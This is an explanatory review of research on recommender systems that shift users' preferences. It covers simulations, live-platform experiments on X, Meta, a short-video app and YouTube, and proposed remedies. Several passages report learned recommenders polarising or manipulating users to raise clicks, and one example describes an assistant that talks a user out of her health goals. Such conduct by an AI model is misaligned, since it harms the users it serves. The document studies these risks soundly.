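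Retraining on old logs can have a similar effect. Suppose nine in ten hook viewings in the log are by people who have watched a hook before. Hooks then average 18.8 minutes, compared with 10 for calm items. A system that ignores each user's earlier viewing will recommend hooks to newcomers, although a newcomer stays for only 8 minutes.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests in a small game whether programs learn to give up points now for more points later. In each round, a program either cooperates or defects. If it cooperates, it loses half a point in that round and gains one point in the next. A program that learns only from the current round should therefore defect, and ordinary learners almost always did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many programs in parallel and regularly replaces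 the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each one still learned only from the current round.

Cooperation sometimes appeared without any selection. In three of five runs, a standard method called Q-learning came to cooperate 80 to 90 percent of the time, even though it was set to give future rewards no weight. A program that usually repeats its last action tends to cooperate just after it has cooperated, so the current choice gets credit for the previous choice's effect, as in the log of hook viewings.

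Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as if it didn't exist, and they warn that a seemingly harmless change in training can reveal it. As a remedy, they propose context swapping, which rotates the programs through different copies of the game so that when one program gives up reward, another usually benefits. In the game, this brought cooperation down to near its usual level. A platform could do the same by moving each version of its recommender to a different group of users every day.

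### Experiments on simulated users

The remedy failed in the same paper's simulation of a news service. The simulation assumes that people become more interested in whatever type of article the system ranks first, and that they use the service more if that article interests them. In 20 trials, selection among 20 systems made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The user base changed faster too, and typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps. When Krueger and colleagues compared equally accurate systems, selection increased the drift only above 60 percent accuracy, which suggests that a system has to be fairly accurate before it can exploit the effect. Because they built the drift into the simulation, the experiment shows only that selection can make it worse.

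Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) gave a stricter test for this behaviour in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Under their test, a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later tastes.

They simulated a program that recommends 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance of clicking on any other. The simulation assumes, based on research on social media users, that posts from the opposing side make her more partisan. If, for illustration, each right-wing post raised her chance of clicking on a left-wing one by five percentage points, seven of them would raise it to 75 percent, the highest the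 simulation allows. If the program then showed her 23 left-wing posts, she would click on about 18 of the 30, compared with 12 if all 30 were left-wing.

The program learned a strategy of this kind. It used roughly the first quarter of the posts to find out which side a user was on, then showed her mostly the opposing side for the second quarter and mostly her own side for the rest. It did the same to users whose tastes had not appeared in training. It showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, posts that suited their original tastes.

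A much simpler strategy earned about as many clicks. It chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept producing the manipulative strategy when a safer one was available. The similar click totals also mean that deliberate tampering brought little extra reward in their simulation. The simple strategy may not have been entirely safe, since its random posts would have polarised some users by chance.

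Carroll and colleagues moved from showing that recommenders can shift preferences to predicting the shifts. Their simulation represents each taste as a direction on a circle. Users start near 130 degrees but are easier to engage near 270 degrees, because their choices are most predictable there. They also drift towards tastes that they expect the platform to satisfy. A recommender trained on long-run engagement moved users far from their initial tastes and gathered them in one region. A myopic recommender had a similar but weaker effect. Total engagement was 7.49 with long-run training and 5.71 with myopic training. However, judged by users' initial tastes, the items they chose were worth −0.08 with long-run training and 1.99 with myopic training.

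Carroll and colleagues then trained a model on past menus and choices to forecast how tastes would change. It predicted users' next tastes almost as well as a method given the simulation's true rules, and it could forecast the effects of a recommender that was not in its training data. A company could use such a model to check a new recommender before launching it. But the researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender would gain from manipulating users, and real tastes probably follow more complicated rules.

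### From simulations to real people

Some later studies have used real people. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, a 2025 laboratory study, found that a recommender's cues changed how participants rated songs, particularly when they trusted the recommender. Participants decided how much to trust it within about ten trials. The changed ratings may not reflect a lasting change in taste, though.

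In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) found that a week of sleep reminders on a live short-video platform led to weeks of extra use. They attribute this to the platform's model detecting a preference users already had. Neither study shows that a recommender learned to change people's tastes because the change was profitable.

User tampering would be hard to show, because it involves a comparison with a world where recommendations don't affect tastes. A platform could approximate that comparison by adapting the randomized chess experiment. It would give one random group a recommender trained on the next click and another group one trained on long-run engagement. After a year, it would show both groups the same menus. Even if their choices differed, the platform would still have to find out whether the change in tastes had itself raised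 the system's reward.

### Which preferences should count?

Even if we could measure the shift perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether Ana is better off. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more.

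Suppose a recommender could change Ana in one of three ways:

- **Opera:** She starts out bored by opera. After a year of recommendations, she loves it and gives up her football evenings for it.
- **The compulsive feed:** She comes to crave short clips, scrolls through them for two hours a night, and wishes she didn't.
- **Low expectations:** She used to love demanding documentaries. After years of dull recommendations, she has forgotten about them and is content with whatever appears.

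The table shows how four standards would judge each change, taking the baseline to be a recommender that picks items at random.

| Preferences that count | Opera | Compulsive feed | Low expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier ones | Worse off | Worse off | Worse off |
| Later ones | Better off | Better off while scrolling, worse off afterwards | Content |
| Those she endorses on reflection | Better off | Worse off | Depends on whether she knows what she is missing |
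| Those she would have had under the baseline | Worse off | Worse off | Possibly no worse off |

Judging the shift by Ana's **earlier preferences** protects her from a platform that changes her tastes to suit itself. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* applies this standard by measuring welfare as a user's average enjoyment minus the distance between her final and initial opinions, with a weight on each part. Suppose both weights are 0.5, Ana's liking for opera rises from 0 to 0.6, and her average enjoyment is 0.5. Her welfare is then 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05, so by this measure she would have been better off never clicking.

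The best objection to this standard is that it treats all growth as damage. The standard also depends on when the record begins. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist on the first day, a system that follows his earlier preferences will keep him one, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. People can also be wrong about their own futures. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one.

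Judging by **later preferences** counts what Ana has gained from opera, but it also rewards a system for making people easy to please. In Bob's case, the first conspiracy video is worth −100 to him and each later one is worth 100, because by then he wants them. The total over three rounds is 100, and over any period longer than two rounds the system scores best by converting him. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks apply much the same standard, since each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment. Judging only by a person's final preferences doesn't solve the problem. The same paper describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant soothes her worries about her health until she is happy with fast food.

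**Reflection** gives the most plausible verdict on the compulsive feed, because it separates Ana's craving from her considered view of it. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar distinction when they measure welfare by what the reflective self gains. But Ana has to reflect with her current tastes and beliefs, which the platform helped form. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes asking whether a person, judging by her preferences at the end of a period, would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. Ana might say no if she has forgotten about documentaries. The platform could test this better by showing her good documentaries for a month and asking again, but that would change her tastes further.

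**A baseline** separates the platform's influence from changes that would have happened anyway. The objection is that every baseline is also an influence. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, random recommendations also moved users' tastes, in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. A random selection from a poor catalogue might lower Ana's expectations even more than the platform did, which would make the platform's dull feed look harmless. The choice of baseline can also reverse the judgment. Ana's love of opera is a departure from what random menus would produce, but it is what one would hope for from a good music teacher.

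Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight formal standards and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Under one of the cautious standards, an action is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could have. Doing nothing always meets this standard, but often few other actions do. Carroll and colleagues still think acceptable compromises are possible, since people help one another without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

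Informed reflection works best in these three cases, but it is the hardest standard for a platform to measure. Earlier preferences are easier to record, and comparing against them would flag both bad changes, though it would also wrongly flag the change involving opera. They could therefore be a useful warning sign, as long as nobody treats the warning as proof that a change is bad.

### Penalising the shift

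One technical response is to make the system's reward account for the shift in preferences. Carroll and colleagues add two terms to the engagement reward: how much the user would have valued the chosen items with her initial tastes, and how much she would have valued them with the tastes she would have developed under random recommendations.

The system's choice depends on the weights. Two hooks hold Ana for 28 minutes, but with her initial tastes they would have held her for only 16 (8 each). Two calm items hold her for 20 minutes either way. If the score is only her actual engagement plus $w$ times the engagement under her initial tastes, hooks score $28 + 16w$ and calm items $20 + 20w$. The system chooses the calm items only if $w$ is above 2.

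In the simulation, all three terms had equal weight. The penalty raised the value of the long-run system's recommendations, as judged by users' initial tastes, from −0.08 to 6.21. It also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent. The paper describes this drop as slight, but a company that depends on engagement would need a strong reason to accept it.

The method also relies on the forecast of how tastes will change. When the researchers trained an unpenalised system on simulated users, they used their model to estimate its combined score at 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. The estimates still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, which is enough to choose between them but not to judge whether either is safe. Because such a penalty applies to any departure from the chosen tastes, it would discourage opera as well as hooks.

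Kanwal and Tran propose a strict limit instead. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance at step $t$ between the average tastes a recommender would produce and those a baseline would produce. The recommender must satisfy

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_t \le \delta \text{ at every step}$$

where $B$ is an influence budget and $\delta$ is a cap. Suppose Ana's liking for chess would stay at 0.2 under the baseline, while the platform raises it by 0.05 a week. The weekly gaps are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, so a budget of 0.5 runs out after four weeks. If her liking then stays at 0.4, each further week adds another 0.20, even if the platform does nothing more to change it. Over a long period, the budget therefore leaves room only for temporary or very small changes, which rules out most acquired tastes.

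Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but $\Delta_t$ measures the distance from the baseline, not from the previous step. A cap of 0.2 would allow the whole shift to happen in one week. Because the formula compares averages, it could also miss a recommender that was equally likely to make Ana love chess or hate it.

The paper reports no experiments and does not specify which baseline to use, though it suggests a human tutor as one possible comparison for educational software. It concedes that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone who is already addicted, because staying close to that baseline means staying addicted.

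### Removing the reward for the shift

Another approach lets tastes change but doesn't reward the system for changing them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) divide the world into ordinary and delicate parts. A part is delicate, as a person's political beliefs are, if designers can't easily write down a good target for it and a system with a reason to influence it could easily harm it. A path-specific objective leaves out any reward that an action brings by changing a delicate part.

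The system calculates how many minutes each plan would yield if Ana's tastes stayed as they are. The hooks would yield 8 + 8 = 16 minutes and the calm items 20, so it shows her the calm items. The extra 12 minutes from the second hook don't count because they depend on a change in her tastes. This removes the reward for creating a habit, but it does not stop a platform from serving one that already exists. If Ana has already picked up the habit on a rival service, the system shows her the hook, as a myopic platform would.

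It also doesn't prevent accidental shifts. Suppose the hook holds Ana for 12 minutes the first time. If the system treats her tastes as fixed, it predicts 24 minutes from two hooks and 20 from the calm items, so it shows the hooks and she forms the habit anyway. A large enough penalty would prevent this. But Krueger and colleagues think removing an incentive to change preferences is often better than rewarding a system for preserving them, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

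The approach is safe only if unintended effects are unlikely to do harm, a property Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people face influences from many directions. But they also describe a case in which stability fails, where the content that most interests someone with a particular world view would also radicalise her.

They tested the method in a version of the simulated news service by Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Over 100 runs, it slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15 percent to training time. The drift continued because users in this simulation become more interested in anything they see. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often. Context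 swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it by making the systems more accurate.

A real platform would also have to decide what counts as delicate. In the simulation, users' tastes counted as delicate but their loyalty to the service did not, so a system could still gain by building loyalty. Where loyalty is partly a compulsive habit, that choice would leave much of the problem unsolved. The designers would also need to estimate users' tastes and how those tastes would normally develop. Experiments alone can't identify path-specific effects over several steps, so calculating them requires a simulation or further assumptions about cause and effect.

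The assumed tastes also need regular updating. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if a user develops an interest in politics on her own, a system with a fixed model of her preferences will keep recommending what she used to like. Updating the model at each decision avoids this, but the model then also includes any changes to her preferences that earlier recommendations caused.

A path-specific objective would also give a platform no reason to help Ana acquire a taste for opera. If her first opera clip bores her after five minutes, the system scores every later clip at five minutes too, even though she might watch for longer if she came to enjoy opera.

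## What experiments on live platforms show

The evidence so far that recommenders can shift what people want comes mostly from models and simulations. Experiments with real users are rarer, and their results seem to conflict. Some find effects that last for weeks, while others find almost none. The results are easier to reconcile if we consider where a user's history could have been stored in each experiment: her tastes, her knowledge, the platform's model of her, or her account settings.

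### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between its algorithmic "For you" feed and a "Following" feed, which showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Because users could switch feeds themselves, outside researchers could run an experiment without X's cooperation.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, and 4,965 of them completed the study. At the start, 76 percent used the default algorithmic feed and 24 percent used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to keep to it for about seven weeks and answer a final survey. About 85 percent said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

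This design contains two experiments. In one, some people who had been using the chronological feed turned the algorithm on. In the other, some people who had been using the algorithm turned it off. The table shows the effect of each switch, in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and kept it.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
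| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off are. That alone wouldn't prove that the effects differ in size, since one result can narrowly pass a test that another narrowly fails, but the gap here is wide. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If turning it off had the opposite effect, the index would have fallen by 0.12, but it rose by 0.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04 either way.

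Neither switch changed which party people identified with, or how much warmer they felt towards their own party than towards the other. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

### Why turning it off changed so little

To see what the algorithm promoted, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17 percent of the algorithmic feed and 15 percent of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts from political activists (27 percent, compared with 22 percent in the chronological feed) and fewer from news organisations (11 percent, compared with 27 percent).

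Some people who turned the algorithm on then followed the activists it showed them. Those follows can remain after the recommendations stop. If Ana follows a conservative activist the algorithm showed her and later returns to the chronological feed, the activist's posts will still appear there.

Gauthier and colleagues tested this by looking at what participants' chronological feeds contained at the end of the study, including the feeds of people who were using the algorithm at the time. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, about 24 in 100 posts in it came from conservative accounts for those who had turned the algorithm on, compared with about 15 for those who hadn't, a difference of 9 percentage points, or 60 percent. The chronological feed doesn't use X's ranking model, so the difference came from participants' account settings, which preserved the effects of their earlier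 use.

This may also explain the other half of the experiment, in which people who had used the algorithm for years turned it off. They saw more posts from news organisations, but the share of conservative content did not change significantly, possibly because they had already had time to follow the accounts the algorithm promoted.

The claim that the algorithm's effects last depends on comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds, because nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often college-educated and more frequent users of X. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups could also differ in ways they didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

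Opinions can also last without follows. If a post in August convinces Ana that immigration is the most important issue, she may still think so in September, even if she never sees the activist's posts again. The experiment shows that participants kept seeing the content because of the accounts they followed, but not how much of the change in opinion depended on continuing to see it. Researchers could find out by asking a random half of participants to unfollow the accounts they had added.

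### Meta's experiment had only one direction

Before the X experiment, the best evidence on feed algorithms came from Facebook and Instagram. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes an experiment on 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October to December 2020. Academics designed the experiment with Meta, which could not censor the findings. They gave some users a chronological feed and kept the others on the usual algorithmic feed.

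People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But they reported no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

This experiment only turned the algorithm off, so it does not rule out that the algorithm affected people's politics when they first joined. Any accounts that Facebook's algorithm had led people to follow would have stayed in their chronological feeds. Turning the algorithm off on X had no detectable effect on opinions either.

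It doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm once shifted opinions, though, because Facebook and X promoted different content and X's algorithm favoured one political side. Gauthier and colleagues point to experiments in which people left Facebook, one of which reduced political polarization. If follows matter, leaving should have this effect, because it removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. But it also removes everything else about Facebook, so something else could explain the reduction.

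In a companion experiment, researchers removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. Those users saw less political news and knew less about current events, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

### Sleep reminders that kept people awake

The experiment by Luo and colleagues is the best evidence that a short intervention can have lasting effects through the platform's model. It ran on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users, who spend about 1.8 hours a day on it. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed.

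From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 percent of its users. The boost ended for each user as soon as one reminder appeared in her feed. Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 of these users and 100,000 others for that week and the eight weeks after it.

The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. During the campaign, the group with the boost used the app 14.75 percent more at night and 2.18 percent more overall, or about two extra minutes a day for an average user. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1.0 percent higher for six more weeks before the difference faded. Night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

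These averages include many people who never saw a reminder. The boost raised the share who received one from 2.3 to 18.5 percent. If the boost affected only the additional 16 percent who received a reminder, their total use rose by 13.5 percent and their night use by 93 percent. That is a surprisingly large effect for one short clip, and a reason to repeat the experiment.

### What the platform may have learned

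Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content. Suppose Ana would enjoy celebrity clips, but the system predicts that she wouldn't. It rarely shows her any, so it collects little data that could correct the prediction. The reminder makes the system show her one anyway. When she watches it to the end, the system raises its estimate of her interest and starts showing her related videos, which keep her up later. On this account, the lasting change was in the platform's model, not in her tastes.

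Four tests bear on this account:

- **Who was affected.** People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign showed no change in use. Nor did viewing of live streams, which the video feed's ranking system doesn't control.
- **What the platform recommended.** Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations for games rose by 3.9 percent and the share for anime by 2.5 percent, while books lost 2.4 percent and cars 1.8 percent. Categories that often appeared alongside celebrity content in people's feeds before the experiment tended to gain most.
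- **How people responded.** If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities, people should have become especially likely to watch celebrity-related videos when the platform offered them. Instead, they became more likely to watch what it offered in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities.
- **Who had most to reveal.** Recommendations of celebrity content rose most, by 1.1 to 1.7 percent, among people who had previously received a moderate amount. Luo and colleagues expected this, because the platform should already have known what to show people at the extremes.

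The tests make a simple novelty effect unlikely, since novelty should wear off once the reminders stop. They are less convincing as evidence about celebrities. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity content's share of recommendations rose by only 0.6 percent, from 2.03 to about 2.04 percent, while games gained far more. The differences between people with high, moderate and low previous exposure were also too small to rule out chance.

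Habit is still a strong alternative explanation. Luo and colleagues argue that a habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns, but the mix of videos changed. However, the habit could be staying up late. The platform takes the time of day into account when it ranks videos, and late-night feeds may contain more games and anime and fewer cars and books. A user who stayed up later would then receive a different mix even if the platform had learned nothing new about her tastes. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues also found that the effects of a temporary change in use can last for weeks.

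The platform could separate the two explanations by deleting the campaign week from its records for a random half of the users who had received the boost. That half's extra use would disappear if it depended on the platform's model and continue if the users themselves had changed.

Even if Luo and colleagues are right, it isn't clear whether people were worse off. They may have found videos they enjoyed more, or lost sleep they needed, but the experiment didn't measure enjoyment or sleep.

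### How quickly YouTube forgets

Automated viewers, or bots, are another way to isolate the platform's model, as in the earlier experiment with children's videos. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, made bots watch what real people had watched. They chose 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans. Of these, 32 were centrist and 93 came from the roughly 1 percent of histories with the heaviest far-right viewing.

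For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, with one taking the top suggestion beside each video, one a random suggestion from the same list, and one a random video from the homepage.

For centrist histories, the rule a bot followed made little difference. For far-right histories, bots that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users did, and the gap was larger for more partisan users. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found a similar pattern for far-left viewers. They conclude that YouTube's recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect.

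That conclusion applies to someone who accepts whatever YouTube offers. Suppose a menu of ten videos includes two from the far right. A bot that picks at random watches one of them 20 percent of the time. A person who chooses in proportion to her scores for the videos, 0.9 for each far-right video and 0.1 for each of the others, picks a far-right one 69 percent of the time. Her choices are more partisan than the bot's, but she would not have picked a far-right video if YouTube had recommended none. The real histories may also reflect tastes that earlier recommendations helped to form. The experiment therefore can't separate YouTube's effect on a person's viewing from the effect of tastes that YouTube did not influence.

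A second experiment measured how long past viewing affects YouTube's recommendations. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from one of 44 far-right histories and then switched to a centrist's history. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the suggestions beside each video looked like a centrist's, however long the far-right history had been. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. There, the effect of a longer far-right history also lasted longer.

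How long past viewing affects YouTube's recommendations therefore depends on where they appear. If Ana watches ten videos a day, the suggestions beside her videos would adapt in about three days, but her old viewing could affect her homepage for more than nine. These estimates are uncertain because the bots watched months' worth of videos in two or three days. If the effect of past viewing fades with time as well as with each new video, a real user's recommendations could change at a different speed.

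In one version of the experiment, the bots with the most far-right histories subscribed to the three channels they had watched most, and the results hardly changed. For YouTube viewers who follow recommendations, a few subscriptions therefore seem to matter less than followed accounts do on X's chronological feed. Deleting a bot's watch history, by contrast, removed all visible traces of the topics it had watched.

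### What audits of rabbit holes can show

Other researchers have used bots to look for rabbit holes, and the results depend on the platform, the date and the method. In the experiment with children's videos, Le Merrer and colleagues found that channels for preschoolers changed YouTube's homepage most. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, a 2025 paper discussed below, reviews an audit with 100,000 bots in which recommendations became only slightly more extreme as the bots followed them.

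Audits can also reveal a political lean. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots with new accounts, divided among six political groups. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found that TikTok's recommendations favoured Republican content, and tested whether the popularity of the videos and channels could explain this. Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025) reports on a study that classified 685,842 videos and found that YouTube's short-video feed tended to steer viewers of political clips towards entertainment.

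Many older audits reveal little about path dependence because they did not account for the viewer's past. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube recommendations and problematic content, found that most studies did not consider personalization. Only two of the most recent ones used a browser plug-in to follow real users. An audit without a viewing history can show which videos YouTube links together, but not whether watching one changes later recommendations. Even a good audit with a history measures only how the platform responds to what people watch, not how its recommendations affect what they choose.

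### Slanted menus for 23 minutes

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that resembled YouTube, filled it with real videos and recommendations from YouTube, and controlled which videos participants could choose from. They ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people.

In the first three experiments, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a menu of four. Some people always saw balanced menus, with two videos from each political side, while others always saw slanted menus, with three videos from the same side as the one they had just watched and one from the other. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

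Under this rule, viewing would be state dependent even for a viewer who picked at random, but the effect of her first video would fade. After a liberal opening video, a slanted menu gives her a 75 percent chance of picking another liberal one. Because each menu depends only on the last video, that chance falls to 62.5 percent for the second pick, 56 percent for the third and 53 percent for the fourth. Over the four picks, the expected share of liberal videos is about 12 percentage points higher than with balanced menus.

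Real viewers responded in the same direction. Compared with balanced menus, slanted menus raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points, and the share of conservative videos among conservatives' choices by 12 points. Slanted menus also led moderates who started with a liberal video to watch 7.3 minutes longer in one experiment, and moderates who started with a conservative video to watch 4.9 minutes less in another.

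Moderates were randomly assigned a liberal or conservative opening video. Those who started with a conservative video went on to choose far fewer liberal ones when the menus were slanted, but the opening video had no detectable effect on later choices when the menus were balanced. If it had changed their tastes, it should have affected their choices from balanced menus too. The path dependence therefore came from the rule that built the menus.

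Slanted menus barely changed attitudes. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted menus made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

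A fourth experiment tested rabbit holes by giving 1,032 recruits fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect on attitudes than sequences that stayed at the same level. Almost 90 percent of participants said they had learned something new, so a short session can inform people even if it doesn't change their attitudes.

These experiments didn't use the live YouTube site, and the menus didn't depend on what people had watched before the session. The experiments therefore didn't test a model that builds up over months. Liu and colleagues also warn that they can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on a small group of vulnerable people.

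### Why the results differ

Short exposure may explain why Liu and colleagues found so little, but it can't explain the whole pattern. Their participants spent 23 minutes on the imitation of YouTube, while people spent seven weeks with X's algorithm. But Meta's experiment lasted about three months and found no significant change in attitudes, and a single reminder clip apparently changed people's use for weeks. Liu and colleagues also reviewed a decade of experiments, all published in one journal, that showed people material and then measured their opinions or decisions. Half of them used exposures of 101 seconds or less, and many found strong effects.

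Users' earlier experience with algorithmic feeds explains more of the difference in results. Everyone in Meta's experiment had already been using an algorithmic feed, as had the people who turned X's algorithm off, and neither group's views changed. Views did change among people who turned X's algorithm on after usually using a feed without it. Many of them had probably used the algorithm before, since it dated back to 2016 and was X's default. If so, the experiment may underestimate the algorithm's effect on first-time users.

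Results also depend on which outcome is measured. Several experiments changed time spent or videos chosen without changing attitudes. On X, opinions about current events changed while party identification did not. Meta's researchers focused on polarization, which could stay the same if both sides shifted in the same direction. But the choice of questions can't explain the asymmetry on X, because Gauthier and colleagues asked both groups the same ones. Feelings about the other party can also change, as they did in an experiment on X, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, that moved hostile posts up or down in people's feeds.

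Users' experience, together with the accounts it led them to follow, is therefore the best available explanation for the results on X and a plausible one for Meta's. It doesn't explain why the sleep reminders affected people who already used an algorithmic feed for hours a day. The reminders may have worked because they gave the platform new information, whereas switching to a chronological feed mostly stops the platform from using information it already has.

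### The missing experiment

A direct test of path dependence would randomize the first menus that new users see and then follow those users for a long time. None of these experiments does this. The studies of X and Meta began when most users already had years of history, the bots had histories but no tastes, and participants on the imitation of YouTube made only four choices after the random opening videos.

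A platform could run the missing experiment by giving a random half of its new users extra chess clips in their first week and the other half extra gardening clips. From the second week on, it would build every user's menu in the same way, from that user's own record. If the chess group still watched more chess than the gardening group a year later, the first week would have had a lasting effect.

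To find out whether that effect came from the viewing record, the follows or the users themselves, the platform could divide each group again after a month. It would delete the viewing record of some users, cancel the follows of others (with their consent), do both for a third set and leave the rest alone. It would then show everyone the same menus for a few days. If users in the chess group who had lost both their record and their follows still chose more chess, the remaining difference would be in the users' own tastes or knowledge. The earlier test with information about chess could help separate the two.

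The experiment would need to count people who left, since a bad first week might drive away the users it affected most. Many new users would also have viewing habits from other apps. Sample size would not be a problem, though. With 100,000 users in each group, as in the sleep-reminder study, and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points in how much chess people watch, the platform could detect a difference of half a percentage point.

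## Ways to weaken lock-in and the incentive behind it

Past engagement can affect a user's tastes, her knowledge, her account settings or the platform's model of her, and a remedy that resets one of these can leave the others unchanged. A remedy also has to keep working after the platform responds, because a company that profits from a habit has a reason to rebuild it. Proposals include changing the options users see, changing the stored history, giving users more control, and changing what the platform earns.

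### More varied menus

A platform can reserve part of each menu for items that the user's history gives no reason to show. Suppose each of Ana's menus has ten items, and the platform draws the topic of one at random from 50. If she sees 20 menus a day, chess will fill the random slot about eight times in 20 days. If she would pick chess 30 percent of the time when she sees it, the platform has a 94 percent chance of recording at least one pick in those eight showings. Without the random slot, a platform that wrongly predicted she disliked chess might never correct the error.

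However, most random items will interest her less than the items they replace. Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that fully random recommendations would reduce engagement on Netflix by 16 percent, though making only one item in ten random should reduce it much less.

The best evidence that varied menus can weaken lock-in comes from Liu and colleagues' imitation of YouTube. The opening video had a detectable effect on moderates' later choices only when the menus were slanted. But each person made only four choices, and all the path dependence came from the rule that built the menus.

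Offering variety does much less if past viewing affects choice through the user's tastes. Suppose 95 percent of what Ana has watched is football, the other 5 percent is chess, and her scores follow the squared rule. Even if every menu offers her both, she picks chess only 0.3 percent of the time. A regulator could require variety in what people pick instead of what they see, and Agarwal and Brown's diversity theorem suggests that a platform with a large enough catalogue could comply. But it might have to hide football from someone who wants to watch it. A rule about menus is easier to accept but easier to evade, since a platform can fill the reserved places with videos that nobody would choose.

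Exploration can also lead to the overuse that critics of platforms worry about. If Luo and colleagues are right, the sleep-reminder clips were a kind of accidental exploration, and they kept people up later.

### Forgetting and resets

A platform can also give old behaviour less weight. Suppose Ana has watched 500 football clips and now watches only chess. If the platform counts every clip equally, she will have to watch 500 chess clips before chess makes up half of her record. If each new clip reduces the weight of all the older ones by 2 percent, chess will reach half after 35 clips.

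Faster forgetting frees Ana from her old choices sooner, but it also gives one evening's impulses more influence over her next recommendations. If she watches ten gossip clips in a row after those 500 football clips, gossip makes up 2 percent of her record under equal weights and 18 percent under the faster rule.

A reset deletes a user's whole engagement record at once. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that this cleared a bot's recommendations on YouTube, but a person, unlike a bot, has habits that carry over to the new feed.

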